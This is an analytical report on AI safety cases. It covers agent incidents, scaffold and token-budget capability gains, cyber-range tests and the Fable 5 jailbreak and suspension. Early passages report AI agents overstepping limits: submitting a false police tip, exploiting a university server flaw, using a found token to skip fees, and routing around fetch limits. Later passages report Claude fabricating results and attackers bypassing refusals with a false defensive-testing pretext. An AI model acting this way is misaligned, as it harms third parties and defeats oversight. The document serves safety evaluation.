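Claude submitted a false murder tip to the police through an online form. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, make a purchase or submit anything destructive. Anthropic had not ruled out submitting forms. Most people would probably consider the tip destructive, but Claude had to make that judgement itself. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. The same text would have been harmless in a chat window, where Claude could not have submitted it.

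Most of the other cases fit what Anthropic calls persistence, where Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Claude Mythos Preview needed a tool on a university website for a scientific analysis but could not reach it, so it found a flaw in the university's software and used it to run commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5 found an access token (a kind of password for software) in a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. In other cases, Claude used URL shorteners to get around limits on its page-fetching tool.

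The false tip required no special skill, but in the university case the model had to find and exploit a software flaw. Greater capability therefore made more kinds of accident possible, but an agent doesn't need to be very capable to cause one.

Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it disclosed in July and September. The cases came from tests and internal use, and they don't show how often Claude does such things for customers. Bot Mutiny also reports that a model from another company, Google's Gemini, guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a security test in May.

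According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean developers' forum post summarizing the report, Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. But it adds that users give models vague tasks every day, so it also relies on training and classifiers.

### Containing a model that makes mistakes

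A model that sometimes follows the wrong instructions can still be acceptable if ordinary software limits what it can do. Rescorla describes current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage. For example, the law firm could give its assistant access to only one client's files at a time and let it send email only to colleagues. These limits would hold even if the model followed a hidden instruction.

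Reddy and Gujral recommend strictly separating trusted text from outside text, which they say could have blocked EchoLeak. One way is to label outside text and tell the model never to follow instructions in it. Rescorla's point about markers suggests that this won't be reliable, because the model still has to ignore instructions in the labeled text. It is safer to keep outside messages away from the model whenever it has access to confidential files, because software can enforce that rule.

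Excluding outside messages makes the assistant less useful. Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that Copilot might miss relevant information without them, though they do not measure the loss. The loss surely depends on the job. Someone who searches internal policies would hardly notice, but a salesperson whose mail comes mostly from customers might find the assistant useless. Limiting the assistant's actions also doesn't protect the content of its answers. If an applicant hides praise in a CV, a recruiter's assistant may recommend the applicant without using any tool.

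A developer can also isolate a model from the outside world. By the time it published the October report, Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It had also built tools that blocked every case in the report in tests. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result is weaker evidence that the tools would block new ones. Isolation also limits testing, because an offline test can't fully reproduce how a model behaves on real websites. Some failures may therefore first appear when a customer is using the model.

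Isolating a model from the internet protects outside systems only if the model is actually cut off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed some tests with internet access, and Anthropic did not find the fourth incident, from January 2026, until August or later. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

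Confirmation steps, where the agent asks the user before it acts, take away some of the convenience that makes agents attractive. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 40 times a day and each request takes ten seconds to read. Reading them all takes less than seven minutes a day. But if one request in 10,000 is malicious, the user will see one only about every 250 days, and by then many people will be clicking "approve" without reading.

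The assistant could ask for approval only before risky actions, such as sending a file to a new address. If it made two such requests a day and these included all the malicious ones, one request in 500 would be malicious, and the user would have more reason to read each one. But the developer would have to know in advance which actions are risky. This confirmation step would not have stopped EchoLeak, because loading an image did not look like it needed approval. It could have stopped the false murder tip if someone had been there to read the form, but that test was automated.

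## The same model with better tools and a larger budget

Tools expose a model to hidden instructions, and they also let it finish tasks it failed in its developer's tests. This can invalidate an inability argument without any change to the weights. Testers have a few weeks, a fixed budget and the scaffolds that exist at the time, while users have much longer and may have a better scaffold by next year.

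Testing can prove that a model is able to do something, but it can't prove that the model is unable to, because other people may succeed where the testers failed. An inability argument, however, requires the claim that nobody will succeed while the model is deployed.

### Measuring gains in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put early numbers on this problem. They collected published results on ways to improve a finished model, such as tools, better prompts, scaffolds, picking the best of many answers, and fine-tuning on better data. The results came from different tests, so they converted them to a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trained a model with an amount of computing power $C$, and a new tool makes it as good as a model trained with $C'$ that lacks the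 tool. The gain is then

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

In one example, GPT-3.5 ran inside a scaffold called LATS, which had it try several approaches, test its code and review what went wrong. On a set of programming problems, it beat GPT-4, which had only a simple prompt with a few examples. GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much computing power to train, so on these problems the scaffold improved GPT-3.5's performance by more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have.

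The user pays for this gain when the model runs. LATS goes up to eight steps deep, with five candidates at each step and two calls to the model per candidate, so an answer can take 80 calls instead of one. If a call costs one cent, those 80 calls cost 80 cents, which almost anyone can pay. By contrast, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about 50 million dollars for the computing power that trained GPT-4, which very few organisations could afford.

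Most of the techniques had a gain above 5 on at least one test, and some had a gain above 20. Any extra training they needed usually cost less than 1% of the original training. But the gains were often limited to certain tasks. Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a translation system, had a gain of more than 20 in maths and none in translation.

The individual figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and researchers tend to publish the comparisons that make their methods look good. The measure is also unreliable when more training hardly helps with a task, because even a small improvement then counts as an enormous gain. It can't be used at all when a scaffold lets a model do something that no bare model can do, such as carry out a chemistry experiment with a robot, and these are often the cases that matter most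 for safety.

### Two memory settings and a puzzle test

The clearest recent comparison comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test unrelated to dangerous abilities. It consists of simple computer games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people.

In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled by the low scores of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes them largely to the scaffold. The official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold dropped the oldest messages too. OpenAI switched on two settings it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old history instead of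 deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, has since tried GPT-6 Astra with both kinds of scaffold. The table gives some of the scores and costs from its write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, at different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, adapted scaffold | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, adapted scaffold |
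| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The adapted scaffold was cheaper at every setting. The model did far better in the adapted scaffold with no reasoning effort than in the standard scaffold with maximum effort. A tester with only the standard scaffold could have tried every effort setting and still missed more than a third of the score.

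ARC Prize's *Results* records that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in November 2026. It used the adapted scaffold for that score. With the standard one it scored 70.3%, a figure Mowshowitz quotes from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

ARC Prize told The Decoder that its standard scaffold leaves out settings specific to one company so that comparisons between models are fair. That makes sense for a ranking, but an inability argument depends on the highest score a user could reach. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

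Someone outside the developer may find the better scaffold. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, reports that its scaffold raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from an official 30.16% to 99.95%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the two scores may come from different sets of games, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

OpenAI looked for a fault in the test because the low score was embarrassing. A low score on a safety test is good news for the developer, who has much less reason to check whether the scaffold limited the model's performance.

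### Success rises with the token budget

A user can also get more out of a model by letting it run for longer. The length of a run is usually measured in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the effect of longer runs using cyber ranges, simulated computer networks built for practising attacks.

The institute used two cyber ranges, a corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise and an industrial control system that takes seven. It tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and counted how many steps each completed with different token budgets. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and required no particular skill from the operator.

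This undermines any safety case that assumes an unskilled attacker, because a novice who can't build a better scaffold can still pay for ten times as many tokens.

Newer models made a bigger difference than larger budgets. With the same budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the corporate attack, while Claude Opus 4.6, released about eighteen months later, completed 9.8, nearly six times as many. So most of the growth in this kind of risk came from new releases, which a developer would normally test anyway. But missing the 59% gain from a larger budget is still a large error for a safety case that relies on a model being just below a limit.

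In related work, AISI found that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used per attempt, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. It concludes that accurate tests of cyber ability probably need much larger budgets than testers commonly assume. It also warns that its samples were too small to establish the true success rates, and that it could not precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

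The model can use the extra tokens for one long attempt, exploring and correcting its mistakes, or for many short ones, any of which might succeed. AISI points out that stopping a test early may prevent the step or new attempt that would have worked.

Larger budgets don't help with every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model stopped improving within the standard budget, according to The Decoder. More tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. An argument that a model can't do biology laboratory work, where a result may take days to arrive, is therefore probably less likely to fail as budgets grow than an argument that it can't hack.

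### A hard test that lasted a few months

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step corporate attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Crosley reports in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that by July four publicly released closed models had finished it, the best of them in seven of ten attempts, and that the open-weight model Kimi K3 had finished it in one of ten.

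AISI responded by building harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest was Zero Energy, a company network with stronger security controls. Its designers planted no route into it, so a model had to find weaknesses they did not know about. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the network's design had been through a security review, as a real company's might.

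AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra, from September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November, succeeded in every completed run.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. This suggests a true success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence. The median cost of a run was $168. At that price, the novice in the 2025 safety case by Clymer and colleagues could pay for nearly 180 runs with their budget of just under $30,000.

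Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack. OpenAI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Getting that access might have been one of the harder parts of the attack, so the result is weaker evidence about what the models could do from outside the network. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, the error can't explain why the newer models succeeded where it failed.

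*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the Zero Energy range to hold "for a lot longer". A range is useful for a safety decision only while some models fail it. In July, a failure on Zero Energy could have supported an argument that GPT-5.6 Sol was not capable enough to be dangerous. Now that two models always succeed, the success rate no longer shows which of them is more dangerous, or how either would do against a better-defended network.

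These were new models, so the test does not show that one set of weights became more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored zero whether it was one step from success or twenty, so a pass-or-fail test can give little warning that a model is close to succeeding.

### Intrusions with Claude Code in 2025

Attackers also build scaffolds. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic says a few of the attempts succeeded.

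The group used the same hosted model as other customers and did not retrain it. It added a scaffold that ran several copies of Claude Code at once. *GTG-1002*, named after Anthropic's label for the group, describes some copies as orchestrators that divided and coordinated the work, and others as agents that carried it out. The operators also told Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests, which got them past its trained refusals.

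Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. With humans doing only the remaining 10% to 20%, the same staff could run five to ten times as many intrusions if their time was the bottleneck. But these percentages don't account for the difficulty of the work, and humans still made the most important decisions, such as which organisations to attack and when to go further.

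Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up results, such as passwords that did not work. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully automated attacks. Such obstacles tend to shrink as models become more reliable.

Some security experts doubted the account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he found it hard to believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Critics complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that other companies could use to check the story. Only Anthropic had the full records, and a report about a powerful model and a successful defence was good publicity for the company. The figure of 80% to 90% is more doubtful than the attempted intrusions, because it depends on how Anthropic counted.

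The case is good evidence that attackers will put work into building a scaffold. It is weaker evidence that the scaffold invalidated an inability argument, because nobody has published how far the same version of Claude would have got without it. The attackers' false story about defensive testing got past the safeguards, which is a separate problem.

### How large a safety margin has to be

Davidson and colleagues recommend testing a model with the best tools and scaffolds available and treating the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. They also suggest a safety buffer, so that a developer acts at a lower level of capability than the one it considers dangerous. As an example, they cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time and reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks.

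A 10% pass mark gives limited protection against an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked, because the attacker will try again after each failure. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 65%.

They give no general rule for the size of the buffer. AISI's finding about token budgets offers a way to estimate it. If $S_0$ is the success rate that testers measured with a budget of $T_0$ tokens, and each doubling of the budget adds $g$ percentage points, then the success rate with a budget of $T$ tokens is about

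$$S = S_0 + g\log_2\frac{T}{T_0}.$$

Suppose testers spend $100 per attempt and measure a success rate of 10%, and each doubling of spending adds 4 percentage points. The table adds three hypothetical changes during the deployment window.

| Change | Doublings | Success rate afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 10% |
| Attackers spend $3,200 per attempt | 5 | 30% |
| The price of tokens halves twice | 2 | 38% |
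| A better scaffold needs an eighth of the tokens | 3 | 50% |

A developer who considers 50% unacceptable would therefore have to act when the test result reaches 10%. If each doubling added 6 percentage points instead of 4, the final success rate would be 70%, so the margin depends heavily on $g$. Testers can measure $g$ by running the same model with several budgets. They can't safely reuse a value measured on an older model, because newer models gain more from extra tokens.

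The formula works only for success rates in the middle of the scale, because a rate can't go above 100% and a model that has failed every attempt gives testers no trend to extrapolate. Counting partial progress, as AISI did with its 32 steps, helps. If a larger budget takes a model from step 5 to step 12, testers can see that it is improving even though it still scores zero on the full task.

### Forecasting later gains

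Token prices and attackers' budgets are fairly easy to predict, but future scaffolds are much harder. Researchers mostly forecast by extending past trends in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. AISI compared that time with the number of tokens an agent needs, across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, and The Decoder reports that the relationship follows a power law. Testers could use this relationship to estimate the budget a model would need for a longer task than any they have tried.

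METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that their capability in software engineering has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, it grows about sevenfold in a year. The headline suggests that earlier forecasts of cyber ability were already too low by May 2026.

These trends include the effect of new models, so a sevenfold margin would probably be too large for a model whose weights stay the same. A safety case needs an estimate of how much a year of better scaffolds improves a model with fixed weights. The simplest way to measure this would be to retest a year-old model with today's best tools and compare the result with the one at release. Davidson and colleagues called for controlled experiments on how such gains grow over time and how they combine. They suspect that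 two improvements worth a factor of 5 each give less than a factor of 25 together, but they had too little data to say how much less.

A developer that hosts the model can leave a smaller safety margin if it keeps checking the model after release, because it can correct a mistake. It can monitor how customers use the model, repeat the tests when a better scaffold appears, and restrict some features or the number of requests. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of this control and also has to allow for hostile fine-tuning.

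A margin would also require the developer in the invented example to restrict a model that fails nine times out of ten, even though many such models would never have become dangerous. Developers are most tempted to shrink the margin when a model has just reached it, because they have already paid for the training.

### When no inability argument is left

A developer may eventually build a model that no margin can cover. OpenAI reached this point for cyberattacks in August 2026, while preparing GPT-6 Astra. Under its rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level of cyber capability if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. A model also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including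 GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. After preliminary tests of Astra, it announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level.

That wording rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer, because an inability argument fails once the developer can no longer rule out the ability. In AISI's view, its later results on Zero Energy support the Critical rating for both Astra models.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it based its safety case on safeguards. OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

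On these tests, the share of requests that got through fell about fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. With the same number of attempts, total harm would fall only if each success with Astra did less than about five times as much damage as one with GPT-5.6 Sol. That is far from certain, because Astra always breaks into a network where its predecessor always failed. Monitoring and account bans should also stop some of the attempts that get past the refusals.

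An inability argument can in principle become valid again, because a model's ability to cause harm also depends on its targets. If companies fixed the weaknesses that the Astra models exploit, the same weights would be less dangerous. The National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin. But thousands of organisations would have to act, and some run systems that are hard to update.

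Until then, the case for releasing such a model depends on safeguards that attackers keep trying to get past. OpenAI re-tests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and uses automated attackers to look for new ones. The re-tests show whether the earlier jailbreaks are still blocked, but the testers' time and budget again limit the search for new ones.

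## A safeguard bypassed within days: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon got past its safeguards, the US government then restricted who could use it, and Anthropic withdrew it on 12 June. The model returned on 1 July with a stricter classifier.

### One model under two names

Fable 5 runs on the same weights as Claude Mythos 5 and differs only in its safeguards, according to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, but Anthropic released Mythos 5, which lacks the cyber safeguards, only to members of Project Glasswing, a small group of organisations that defend important software.

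Anthropic's case for general release rested on safeguards because the model was too capable to support an inability argument. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests without safeguards, the shared model wrote a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) for part of the Firefox browser in 88.4% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable Claude model open to everyone, did so in 8.8%. AISI judged that the model could attack small, poorly secured company networks once it had access to them.

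The most important safeguard was a classifier system with two stages. A probe reads the model's internal signals in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second model, and the two together determine whether to block it. If it is blocked, Opus 4.8 answers in Fable 5's place, and the user gets a notice. As long as the classifiers work, an attacker gets no more help with hacking from Fable 5 than from Opus 4.8, which anyone could already use.

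In a benchmark of 410 attempts to build exploits, the classifiers flagged 407, but only after 27 turns on average. The early steps probably look like ordinary programming. 10a Labs, a testing firm, found that the classifiers reacted to the overall pattern of a conversation once enough of it had appeared, not just to risky words.

### The safety margin

Many cybersecurity requests are equally useful to attackers and defenders, so Anthropic has to choose how suspicious a request must look before the classifiers block it. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this the safety margin. For Fable 5 the margin was much larger than at any earlier launch, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

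Suppose a classifier gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and one day's traffic contains a million harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones. The table shows invented results for three score limits.

| Block every request above | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 990 | 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 999 | 50,000 |

Lowering the limit from 0.5 to 0.2 stops nine more harmful requests but also blocks 40,000 more harmless ones. That trade-off is worth making if one successful attack could shut down a hospital, but not if the worst result is a defaced web page.

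A wide margin also makes jailbreaks harder. If an attacker disguises a harmful request so that its score falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the request gets past a limit of 0.5 but not 0.2.

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer only to a request inside the safety margin, so the answer is unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak makes the model do one specific harmful thing. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, so an attacker doesn't need a new trick for each step.

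It can be hard to tell which kind of jailbreak someone has found. A successful jailbreak shows what a method achieved once, but someone else might achieve more with it. AISI's work on Fable 5 before its release is an example.

### What testers found before the release

Anthropic, the US government, AISI and several private firms spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The table gives the main results from the system card.

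| Tester | System attacked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two narrow jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | No success in 2,000 submissions |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of tasks, against 57% with Opus 4.8 and its usual safeguards |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Exploited a Firefox flaw, after five days spent adapting an earlier method |
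| AISI | Fable 5 | Answers to single harmful questions within hours, and parts of longer attacks about two days later |

Nobody found a universal jailbreak. But most attempts did not target Fable 5 itself, and bug bounty participants could not automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which a real attacker might do. AISI had made the most worrying progress and was still working on its method when Anthropic released the model.

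Anthropic wrote at launch that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time. To help catch them, it began storing all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days.

It also expected the classifiers to "hold up for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", without defining "hold up". If the phrase meant experts would get no harmful answers, AISI had disproved it before the launch. If it meant they would find no universal jailbreak, the Amazon report didn't disprove it either. A more precise claim would have made it easier to agree, three days later, on whether the safeguards had failed.

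### From release to suspension

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or at the government's request.

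Accounts of what happened on Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details.

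At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working at Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 at about 10 p.m. Nolan notes that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

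### What the Amazon report showed

Most of what the public knows about the report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and received a copy from Anthropic. Amazon's researchers used a series of prompts to get Fable 5 to identify flaws in software. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris says the software was open-source code with known weaknesses, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

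Anthropic then checked whether weaker models could do the same. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had got only as far as the safety margin, which would make this a minor jailbreak.

This is good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained were not very dangerous. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because success on an easy task doesn't show whether it would work on a hard one. To find out, testers would have to try it on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but its published account doesn't describe a test of this kind.

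### The government's concern

Anthropic said the directive gave no details of the security concern, so this account of the government's reasoning relies on what officials told the press. They reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could bypass the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. An official also told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos.

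This concern is more about the abilities behind the safeguards than the flaws Amazon's researchers found, so Anthropic's comparison with weaker models doesn't fully address it. Someone who believes one successful bypass makes a worse one likely could reasonably want to act before anyone finds it.

There may have been other evidence. Nolan cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

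Anthropic objected that recalling a model over one narrow potential jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if it became the industry standard. It believes that every safeguard in use today is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. If so, a rule against any model with a jailbreak would take every model off the market. But officials described a rule that applied only to models at Mythos's level or above, so it would have affected other developers only once their models reached that level.

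Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted the process for doing so to be transparent, set out in law and based on technical facts.

### What independent experts said

Moussouris told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than the report justified. In her view, the researchers had got Fable 5 to find flaws, fix them and test the repairs, which is what defenders need from it. She is the most useful outside witness because she had read the report, though Anthropic chose to show it to her.

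Dozens of security practitioners signed an open letter against the export controls. They wrote that models of this class are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop. If so, Fable 5 hardly needed its special safeguards. The claim goes further than Anthropic's own defence, which was that the model's abilities were exceptional but the jailbreak had not given access to them. It also fits poorly with Anthropic's test results, in which the shared model exploited Firefox ten times as often as Opus 4.8.

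Other critics objected mainly to the process. Senator Mark Warner said restrictions on exporting such models might sometimes be warranted, but only under clear rules and consistent standards. Anthropic and the administration were already in a legal dispute over military use of Claude, and Warner questioned whether security was the real motive. Sacks denied any connection to the dispute.

A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the jailbreak as isolated. The later repair supports this criticism somewhat, because it shows that a fix was possible. But Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier within the 90-minute deadline, so pausing access was probably the only way to meet it.

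### The repair and its price

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour described in the Amazon report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through are too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both "extraordinarily strong".

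The government allowed Mythos 5 back first, on 26 June, for a set of US organisations. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but only vetted users can use it. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The figure of 99% covers only the reported technique, and a determined attacker would next try a variation designed to avoid the new classifier.

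The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how much more often. If it wrongly flagged one extra request in 200, a programmer who makes 100 requests a day would have one more request flagged every two days. Opus 4.8 would answer that request, so the programmer would get a weaker answer rather than a refusal.

Wrongly blocking requests can reduce security as well as convenience. A defender who can't use the best model to check a program may leave a flaw in it for an attacker to find. Security workers complained on launch day that Fable 5 wouldn't help with basic defensive tasks, and the repair made this worse.

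### A score for jailbreaks

Part of the dispute arose because Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores to find its level.

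| Criterion | What it measures | The Amazon case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | None, if weaker public models can do the same |
| Breadth | How many different attack tasks it works on | Several flaws and one exploit demonstration, with wider use unknown |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with AI it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Probably low, as Moussouris describes a manual process with several steps |
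| Discoverability | How easily attackers can obtain the technique | Low if only trusted researchers had it, higher if a hostile group was already using it |

The assessment ends if a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon case scores zero and is therefore CJS-0, regardless of the other three scores. Assessors may raise a level if they think the scores understate the danger, for instance because a jailbreak has no quick fix, but they may not lower it.

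An official who believed the technique could unlock more of Mythos 5's abilities would score the first criterion higher and could reach a very different level. The scale doesn't resolve that disagreement, but the two sides can use it to identify which test would help settle it. Anthropic proposed the scale after the suspension, and its own case scores zero, so outsiders have good reason to check how the criteria are weighted.

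Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before then would have been serious. Today it would score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak can therefore become less severe without any change in the model.

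This makes sense for judging the extra harm from one jailbreak, but if one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's models score lower, even though attackers are better off than before. A developer could then truthfully report less severe jailbreaks while total risk was rising.

The scale covers only cyberattacks, so it doesn't help with gaps in other safeguards. For example, Begeek's *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* (2026) reports that users could easily get around Claude Opus 4.6's limits on sexual content and that Anthropic still offered the model in August.

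### Fewer blocks on biology

Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It feared the model could help someone develop a biological weapon, and had not yet built a classifier precise enough to separate dangerous questions from ordinary ones. Waiting for one would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

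On 7 August the company announced an update that had cut biology blocks by about 85% in its tests. The company had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5 could now help users interpret lab results or understand symptoms. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

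A fall of 85% doesn't show whether the classifier became more accurate or just more permissive. In the invented example, moving the limit from 0.2 back to 0.5 would block 80% fewer harmless requests, but it would also let through ten harmful requests a day instead of one. A more accurate classifier could achieve the same reduction and still let through only one.

The share of harmful requests blocked before and after the update would distinguish these possibilities. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no rates. The update may well have been safe, since a classifier that blocks nearly all of biology has a lot of room for improvement, but outsiders can't confirm that from the published figures.

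### Searching for flaws with Fable 5.1

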